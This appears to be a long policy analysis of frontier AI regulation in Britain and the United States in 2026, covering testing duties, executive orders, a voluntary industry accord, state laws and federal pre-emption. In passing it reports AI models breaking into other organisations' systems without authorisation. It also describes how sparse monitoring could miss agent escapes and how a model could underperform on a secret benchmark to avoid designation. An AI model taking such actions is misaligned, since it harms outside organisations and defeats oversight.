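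On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how to use the bill against AI-enabled attacks and loss of control, including by having near misses identified and reported. A week later the government tabled an amendment. It says it aims to understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation would set out the details after consultation with industry.

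Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause much more broadly. On her account, the government would have wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require them to test their models, with sanctions for those that refused. If an energy company or data centre used a model, the model and its developer could both come within the law.

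On that reading, the clause would go beyond the original idea of a critical supplier. When a hospital buys the medical app, only the app's maker is its direct supplier, but the new clause could also apply to the model's developer. It would still require a link to an essential service, so it would probably not cover a model that no such service used, however dangerous the model was.

Smith opposes the clause and objects most to how the government introduced it. It came at the last stage where the Lords can make substantial changes, after the Commons had finished its detailed scrutiny, and she expected 26 October to be the only real chance to debate it. The clause also leaves the details to secondary legislation, which Parliament can usually accept or reject but not amend. The promised consultation would help industry more than MPs. But a frontier bill drafted from scratch might take two years,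 and the incidents that prompted the clause were only three months old.

### Would a testing law cost Britain the best models?

On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. His argument has three premises:

1. Companies in other countries make the leading models.
2. A legal duty to submit to testing could lead those companies to withhold their models from Britain.
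3. Losing the models would do more harm than the testing would prevent.

The first is broadly true, and the government's critics accept it. The business committee says most of the advanced models come from firms based in the United States and China. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Reynolds concluded this was "not something any one country could pass a law for".

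That doesn't follow for a law on sales. Constantin reports that Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The EU and South Korea already set such terms for foreign developers, and Britain sets them for foreign makers of medicines. Reynolds is more convincing when he says that it is "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). A British statute could not stop a company from training a dangerous model in California, or a criminal abroad from using it against a British hospital.

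The EU's experience is relevant to the second premise, since most leading developers signed the EU's code and kept selling there. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers delayed or withheld 11 percent of model releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK, compared with the United States.

She treats the British figure as evidence that regulation is already causing delays. But the UK has no frontier AI statute, so most of the EU's delays may be caused by something other than the AI Act, such as data protection law or companies' decisions to launch at home first. If adopting EU-style rules raised the British rate to the EU's, about four more releases in every hundred would arrive late or not at all, which would be a modest loss unless one of them was the best model of its year.

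A British testing law might cause more trouble than the EU's AI Act has, for two reasons. The UK has about 70 million people to the EU's 450 million, so a developer gives up less by staying away. The duty Reynolds rejected is also stricter than the EU's, since the AI Act does not make developers wait for a government body to test their models. The European evidence makes a general withdrawal from Britain look unlikely, but it is a weaker guide to whether the most capable models would be delayed.

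AISI's access is separate from customers' access. Officials fear that AISI could lose its early access to American systems if the UK creates a regulator, according to a Guardian report that Constantin relays. The case of Mythos gives this fear some support, because AISI dealt with Anthropic before the company deployed the model, while the EU spent months asking for access. But the EU's AI Office did not yet have its enforcement powers, so the comparison mainly shows the value of an established relationship with the company. Parliament could reduce the risk by keeping AISI separate from any new regulator and limiting what the regulator could do with AISI's findings. Companies would then have less reason to fear that being candid with AISI would lead to a fine.

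The third premise is the hardest to test, because nobody has measured either side. The loss could be serious, because defenders without the latest models would be at a disadvantage against attackers who had them. Two government pilot programmes used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities across 18 departments, according to Narayan. The business committee replies that people won't adopt AI they don't trust, and cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to the economy. But those estimates cover AI as a whole and don't isolate how much of the gain depends on regulation.

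A testing duty adds little while every leading developer co-operates voluntarily. It would matter if a company refused access, or if AISI found a danger and the company released the model anyway. Days before Reynolds spoke, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, called for testing before release to become the norm, though that would not necessarily require a law. Burnham prefers to seek a global code during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027.

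The government has not applied Reynolds's reasoning consistently. If Smith reads the October clause correctly, ministers have asked for power to make foreign developers test models that essential services use, and so have accepted some risk of losing access in exchange for more safety. A narrow power for critical services is easier to defend than a duty on every frontier release, but the two differ only in degree. Reynolds's argument also has little bearing on several of the other gaps the committee identified. Parliament could protect whistleblowers at developers' London offices, or make it easier for an injured patient to claim compensation, without asking any company to hand over a model before release.

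## The United States executive: voluntary testing before release

The US federal government also tests advanced models by agreement, although for a time it could demand information from developers. In July 2023 seven companies promised President Biden's White House that they would test their systems for safety and security before release, and eight more later made the same promise. Biden's executive order of October 2023 then used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* now lists it as defunct.

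Seventeen months later Trump signed his own order on testing before release. It lets developers choose whether to take part, whereas Biden's order required them to report. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) therefore overstates the similarity when it calls the move "a full circle".

### The order of June 2026

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting leading AI executives to the signing.

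The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for using it. The process for a model that is good at finding and exploiting software flaws would run roughly as follows.

1. The developer asks the government to assess the model, which may still be in development. Officials measure its hacking ability with the classified benchmark.
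2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model". White House and cybersecurity officials advise on the decision.
3. The developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before it plans to release it to other "trusted partners". The framework must protect the company's secrets and the model file during this time.
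4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.
5. The developer releases the model to everyone else when it chooses.

The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, not from the release to the public. If a developer planned to give its model to a group of banks on 1 March, the government could have access from 30 January, and ordinary customers might wait until well after 1 March. The order sets no minimum period between the release to partners and the public release.

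The early release is meant to let defenders, such as banks, find and fix flaws in their own systems before criminals have the same model. Anthropic had already done something similar with Mythos. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. It tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such models where appropriate. These organisations probably have the most to gain, but many have few staff to install the fixes, so a head start of a few weeks may not be enough.

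Under its final clause, the section on testing does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Like AISI, the testers could warn people about a dangerous model but could not use the order to stop its release. The clause does not prevent Congress from passing a licensing law.

The NSA could designate a distilled or unusually efficient model that would fall below California's compute threshold, because the test measures ability and not compute. But the access period is tied to a planned release, so it might never apply to a model that a company uses only internally. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during testing, before any step that the order describes.

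### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, a White House official told Semafor (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). An official also confirmed this to CBS News but gave no details of the contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House briefed the industry on 4 August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among the companies at the meeting.

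The White House does not appear to have since published the framework or a list of the companies that have joined it. Companies that attended a briefing did not necessarily agree to anything.

Earlier testing agreements are a better guide to which companies take part. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the Commerce Department's testing centre in August 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to share early versions of their models with the centre, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Before the briefing, Semafor reported that the framework would probably resemble existing evaluations. If it does, these five companies' models probably go through a process like the one in the order, but it isn't publicly known whether the NSA has designated any of them.

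Nolan reports that smaller laboratories are unhappy with the secrecy. A company that was not at the briefing might have to decide whether to join without having read the terms. A start-up with a strong coding model, for example, would not know who would handle its model file, how officials would use the results, or whether refusing would count against it later.

The government has good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Its tasks might reveal real, unfixed flaws, and a developer that knew the tasks could train its model to do badly on them and so avoid designation. But the government could publish the terms of participation, including the rules on eligibility, confidentiality and the use of results, without revealing the tasks.

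### The September order and the industry accord

On 29 September Trump signed two documents with similar names. The executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), is about terminology. It directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in official communications, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026).

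The new term is likely to cause confusion. Researchers use "superintelligence" much more narrowly, but a federal agency may now use almost the same word for simple software, such as a program that sorts its mail. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, warn readers that "Super Intelligence" in the title of the second document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, refers to AI in general.

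The accord is voluntary, and Trump published it on his social media platform. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies' signatories as chief executives Sundar Pichai (Google), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) and Jensen Huang (Nvidia), along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. Meta signed even though it had refused to sign the EU's code of practice. Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed the code, are not on the list.

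The companies promised "four layers of controls and audits". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text.

| Layer | What each company promised | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release | The company's own staff |
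| Internal check | Make sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | A separate internal team |
| External check | Have an outsider assess whether the controls work as intended | An independent auditor or evaluator |
| Board oversight | Receive reports from the people who run and check the controls, and see that the company fixes problems | An independent committee of the company's board |

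The accord covers some risks that the June order leaves out. Its first layer covers biological and chemical threats as well as cybersecurity, and applies during training. The companies also promised controls against models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Mascellino connects this wording with the summer's incidents. By then, Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models accessing other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had reported incidents of their own.

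No government body takes part in any of the four layers. The company chooses its own external auditor, who checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company also decides what the controls are intended to do. If a developer sets up its monitoring to check one in every thousand sessions in which an agent works alone, and the system does so, the auditor can truthfully report that it operates as intended, even though it would miss nearly every escape. The accord sets no standards for AI comparable to the published accounting standards that financial auditors use, though the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop some.

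Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, though her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules on who may do them.

The accord could still improve safety inside a company that takes it seriously. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An independent board committee that heard such warnings directly might act on them sooner.

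Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks said companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start". The text leaves room for later laws. Consumer law could also apply if a signatory misled its customers about keeping its promises, but words such as "robust" would make a breach hard to prove. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump was also considering a ten-person board to oversee the safety of AI tools, but he did not say who might sit on it.

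### The testing centre and the White House

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023 within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute wrote guidance on testing and, with its British counterpart, evaluated models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on foreign AI and on national security risks, such as hacking and biological weapons. That year CAISI published a comparison of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones.

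In the autumn of 2026, after the order on vocabulary, it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has never had the power to demand a model or stop a release. The June order doesn't mention it by name and puts the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge of the framework. They only have to consult the Commerce Department.

In November 2026 the Associated Press said that officials at the centre had recently been reporting informally to a White House office, which had raised concerns about the centre's independence. The story, which ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), describes a "tiny" division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

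Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, head of its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier.

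White House involvement is not improper in itself, because the president appoints the head of the department the centre belongs to, and somebody has to coordinate the several agencies that share the work under the June order. The lack of publications is a bigger problem. If the testers considered a model dangerous and the White House called it safe, outsiders would have no report to compare with the official statement. The UK's AISI is also part of the government, but it publishes some of its results. There is no public evidence that the White House has changed or suppressed a finding.

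### How voluntary is "voluntary"?

The June order sets no penalty for a developer that does not take part. But *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) warns that such a developer may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, gaining early access to federal cybersecurity resources or being chosen as a trusted partner. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The largest developers could do without that money, but it might be a large share of a smaller laboratory's revenue.

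The government can also designate a company a security risk. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In August 2026 a federal court in California held that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

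That dispute was about how the military could use a model, not about testing. Amodei signed the accord four days after the appeals ruling, but the timing doesn't show he was pressured, since he had long argued for stronger safety measures. Even so, a developer considering refusing a request for access now has reason to think about what else the government could do to it.

A statute would protect developers better in one respect. The EU's AI Act sets a maximum fine, and a developer can challenge a fine in court. Informal pressure has no fixed limit, and a company that loses a contract may never learn whether its refusal was the reason. The June order expressly creates no rights that a company could enforce against the government. Anthropic could go to court only because it was challenging a formal designation.

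Close relations with the government could also lead to lenient treatment. Brockman and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times. Nothing suggests that the donation has affected any test, but outsiders can't easily rule it out because the tests are secret.

The pressure is strongest on companies that want to sell to the federal government. It is much weaker on a foreign developer that releases its models as free downloads and sells nothing to the government, so the framework is voluntary in practice for such a company.

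### Speed and cooperation, and the objections

Supporters of the federal approach argue that cooperation produces results faster than legislation and does not slow the industry. The June order says that the United States leads in AI partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that at the September announcement the vice president also praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

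The argument about speed is strong. The agencies had a framework within 60 days, while the EU took more than five years to go from its first proposal to enforceable duties on models, and the British government has yet to publish its promised bill. The NSA can raise or lower its threshold as models improve, without waiting for a legislature. It also knows a lot about real attacks on computer networks, and it could hardly share some of that knowledge with an ordinary regulator.

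Companies may also be more open with testers who can't fine them, and AISI's early access to models is some evidence of this. But the process was fast partly because it left out the issues legislatures argue about longest, such as penalties, powers to demand access and the rights of people outside the industry. Since the framework is secret, only the participants can judge how good the result of those 60 days was.

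The narrow scope of the June order is easier to defend now than in the long run. Hacking is the danger with the clearest recent evidence, and the government has expertise in it. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not become a covered frontier model if it were only average at hacking. The Commerce Department's centre could still test it if the developer agreed. The EU's code covers weapons as well as hacking.

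The objections also come from within the industry. In December 2026, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* called for government testing of the most advanced models before release, and for making it "mandatory under the rule of law". Microsoft has an interest in such a rule because it can bear the cost of complying more easily than a small rival can. But a company that already submits its models voluntarily has a legitimate complaint if competitors can skip the tests and release sooner. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of Americans in September 2026, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

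A law could require testing without requiring a license. Developers would have to submit their most capable models for testing, and officials could publish a summary of the results, but the company would still decide whether to release its model. Even this limited duty would probably need an act of Congress, because the June order, by its own terms, cannot be used as a basis for mandatory preclearance.

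## State laws in the United States and the dispute over a federal statute

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that binds developers of frontier models. Congress has passed no such law, though its members have drafted several. Since 2025, the Trump administration has tried to stop the states from acting on their own.

### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill. The Act makes developers publish their own safety policies and penalises large developers that break them, but it doesn't set a standard for how safe a model must be.

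The Act addresses "catastrophic risk", which the statute's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A biased hiring tool is far outside this definition. An attack on a hospital's network may also be outside it if a human hacker directs the model at every step, because a person is then overseeing the model.

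Large frontier developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework on ten subjects. These include how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects the model file from theft. If a framework promises that an outside firm will test every new model's hacking ability, a developer that skips the test breaks the law. But the Act allows the developer to rewrite the framework first to make outside tests optional, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, which might embarrass it.

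When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. Developers can include all this in the "system card" that many companies already publish with a model. They may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

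A model used only inside the company that developed it does not need a transparency report. However, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The federal order of June 2026 does not cover this risk. The summaries are confidential, and the office that has to interpret them is best known for handling wildfires and earthquakes.

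SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. A frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The weakness is that "covered employee" includes only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another team who notices a hidden danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

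AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Anyone can also read and check a framework published under the Californian law, whereas developers following the EU's code send theirs to the AI Office. But the Act lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable and gives no official the power to stop a release.

Newsom now wants to go further. In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, he ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November he announced the resulting recommendations, under which companies would have to follow the state's baseline standards and undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could order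 an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap "recursive self-improvement", in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

Those proposals would need legislation, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Two related bills are already law. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

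### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally much stricter than SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025, only after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

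The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, follows California's almost word for word on safety frameworks and transparency reports, but it has no whistleblower section and sets a shorter deadline for reporting most incidents. The biggest difference is that New York creates an office inside its Department of Financial Services to run the law. The office can write rules and consider new reporting requirements without going back to the legislature. It must also agree to any change from quarterly summaries of internal-use risks, and may share those summaries with other government bodies.

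A large frontier developer must have a disclosure statement on file with this office to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement names the developer's contacts and main owners, and must be renewed at least every two years. Developers also share the office's running costs. This system is closer to registering a company than to licensing a model, because the office doesn't have to approve the model first.

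Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The act resembles the other two laws but also requires developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance each year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit requirements start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

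The audit addresses a problem in California, where the attorney general may never learn that a company skipped a promised test unless an employee speaks up. An auditor could discover the omission from the company's records. But a company with an undemanding framework could pass its audit every year.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside these three laws and reports signs of a consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

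### Federal minimum or federal ceiling

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also bar the states from regulating a subject at all. Lawyers call both pre-emption, and the effect depends on whether Congress sets a minimum or a maximum standard.

A federal AI statute could set a minimum that states may exceed or a ceiling that they may not. Federal minimum wage law lets states require higher pay, and many do, whereas federal law has barred states since 1978 from regulating airline fares, even to protect passengers better. If Congress required frontier developers to undergo an audit every two years, Illinois could keep its yearly audit requirement if the statute set a minimum, but would have to drop it if the statute set a ceiling.

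Congress could also bar state laws without creating any federal duties, which would leave developers with fewer obligations than they have now. Members tried this in 2025. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI rules in May, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. In November, Republican leaders tried and failed to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. LawAI, a research institute, noted at the time that they had not published the text of their proposal.

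California's own SB 53 pre-empts any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The state's legislators evidently saw some value in a single statewide rule.

### The order of December 2025 and the courts

President Trump next tried to restrain the states without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It directs the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The suggested grounds include that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations already pre-empt it. States with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some federal broadband money under the order, which calls for a draft statute to pre-empt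 such laws.

An executive order can't repeal SB 53. Only Congress, or an agency using powers Congress has given it, can pre-empt a state law, so the task force has to win in court. The order hasn't deterred states much. They were passing more AI laws six months after it, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), and Illinois enacted its frontier law a few weeks later.

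The main federal target has been a Colorado law about uses of AI. The law banned "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI output that might lead to decisions disfavouring people. A federal proposal singled it out in July 2026, but Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed it.

Nobody appears to have sued over the frontier laws of California, New York or Illinois by early December 2026, but a Minnesota case gives some idea of how such a suit might go. In July, xAI challenged the state's ban on AI tools that create realistic nude images of people, arguing that it violated free speech. The judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after it passed to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed. A developer could make a similar free-speech argument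 against being forced to publish a safety framework, but it would have trouble getting an emergency order against California's SB 53 because the law has been in force for eleven months.

The argument about interstate commerce is also difficult, because in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on the treatment of pigs, even though the law applied to pork from other states and most of the farms it affected were outside California. In testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, Frazier argued that muddled court rulings on interstate commerce had created a false impression of how much the Constitution allows states to do. A court might agree, but it would have to explain why a law about AI models should be treated differently from the pork law.

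### Would one national rule cost less?

Supporters of a national rule usually start with cost. Adam Thierer, of the think tank R Street, told a House hearing that more than 1,000 AI-related bills were pending across the country and warned of a "patchwork of confusing and costly parochial AI policies". This count doesn't show much about frontier developers, because most bills never pass, many concern particular uses of AI, and only three states have enacted a frontier law. A better test is what a large developer must do when both California's and New York's laws apply.

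| Duty | California | New York | Extra work under both laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it and describe ten subjects | Publish it and describe the same ten "in detail" | None, if one document is detailed enough for New York |
| Transparency report at release | Publish on the company's website | Same contents, also on the website | None |
| Summary of internal-use risks | Send to the Office of Emergency Services | Send to the new office in the Department of Financial Services | A second filing each time |
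| Incident report | Send to the Office of Emergency Services | Send to the new office, usually sooner | A second filing for each incident |
| Disclosure statement and fee | None | File at least every two years and pay a share of costs | None; New York only |
| Whistleblower notices and internal channel | Required | Not in the Act | None; California only |

The developer must therefore duplicate only two tasks, and for both it can send largely the same information to a second office. On the normal schedule, this adds four summaries of internal-use risk a year. New York's fee may cost more than the paperwork. If the office cost $10 million a year and ten developers shared the bill equally, each would pay $1 million, about 0.6% of the cost of a $170 million training run.

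Some of this duplication could end even without pre-emption. Both states can designate a federal incident-reporting rule at least as strict as their own, and a developer that follows it then satisfies the state law. Federal officials would first have to write a suitable rule, and New York would still require a copy of each report.

Law firms disagree about how to describe the state laws. Levi and colleagues call them a patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three frontier laws a de facto national standard. "National standard" fits the current duties better, but future duties may become a patchwork. If California required one hacking test before release and New York required another, a developer would have to run both and might have to satisfy conflicting standards. The cost argument is weak against SB 53 and the RAISE Act as they stand, but it would be much stronger against testing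 rules that states drafted separately. It is also stronger for companies that sell hiring tools or chatbots, which can face different state rules on each product.

The argument from the interstate market is better. A developer is unlikely to train one model for California and another for Texas, so a California rule also affects people in Texas. Reason, a libertarian magazine, quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute as saying of state experiments, "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment". Thierer objects that Sacramento and Albany should not dictate policy for the whole country. Texans can't vote out California's legislators, which would be a problem even if compliance were free.

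Thierer also argues that a patchwork would weaken the United States in its competition with China, but two extra filings seem unlikely to do that. The state laws also make allowances for national security. They let developers redact sensitive material, and they exclude lawful federal activity from what counts as catastrophic risk. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A state order to shut down a model that the armed forces were using would be much more serious, and Congress would have good reason to prevent it.

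### The case for state action

Defenders of the state laws point out that no federal rule exists for them to conflict with. In August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed one enacted AI statute, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images published without consent. Without the three state laws, no American statute would require a developer to publish or follow a safety framework.

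State laws can also show which duties work. Hung (2026) draws on telecommunications, self-driving cars and data privacy to argue for "cooperative federalism", in which the federal government and the states share the work and welcome local experiments. The three frontier laws are a reasonable test because each has something the other two lack or do differently. By 2029 it should be possible to tell whether Illinois's audits found anything that California's whistleblowers and New York's officials had missed. Chilson is right that the experiment isn't contained, because a developer will probably publish the same framework everywhere, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. But officials can still learn from the information each duty reveals.

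The last argument is local accountability. A state attorney general can act when federal officials would rather not, and answers to voters who use the models. The three states also make up a large share of the market, which Illinois lawmakers estimate at roughly 40 percent, according to Dougherty (2026).

The states' weak point is expertise. The National Security Agency knows far more about hacking than any state office does, and a confidential summary of risks is little use to an official who can't tell whether the tests behind it were sound. New York's fees could pay for specialists, and California's new register could help the state find qualified auditors, but neither state has yet shown that it can evaluate a frontier model.

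### The bills in Congress

Most serious federal proposals now combine duties on developers with some limit on state regulation. On 20 March 2026, the White House published a legislative framework setting out where Congress should and should not act across seven priorities, including the protection of children (Manatt, *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, 2026). The administration aimed to reduce differences between states through pre-emption.

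The most detailed attempt at a compromise is the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the 269-page discussion draft on 4 June with two more members from each party, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They had not formally introduced it when DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) appeared the next day.

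The federal draft's duties would be familiar to a company that already complies with SB 53. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) lists transparency requirements, critical safety incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and a system of independent verification organisations. In return, the draft would restrict state laws on AI development for three years. Developers would gain a single set of duties, but Illinois might lose its audits before or soon after they began, and California would probably have to set aside its plans for mandatory standards.

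Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal safety framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thinks its sweeping pre-emption would make it do more harm than good as written. The objection is persuasive where the draft would block state rules without setting a federal equivalent. A narrower clause could pre-empt only state duties that duplicate a federal one. The three-year limit helps less than it seems to, because developers now release new frontier models every few months.

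Two other bills would let the government stop a model, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act allows. One, a bipartisan bill introduced in July after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems that it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Officials could use this emergency power only once they knew about a danger, so they would still need incident reports or tests to detect it.

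The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. A ban has the advantage of not relying on companies to judge their own risks, but it depends heavily on the list of traits, which could be broad enough to forbid useful products or narrow enough for developers to design around.

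Members of both chambers of Congress have introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The FRONTIER Act dates from July, and Trahan put forward revisions on 19 November. The press reported on a Senate draft in September, and a SAFE AI Act exists in outline. None of these proposals has become law.

Bills not enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats, who won the November midterms, will then decide which bills get hearings and votes. They still can't legislate alone, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump can veto whatever passes. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argued even before the election that pre-emption would need support from both parties.

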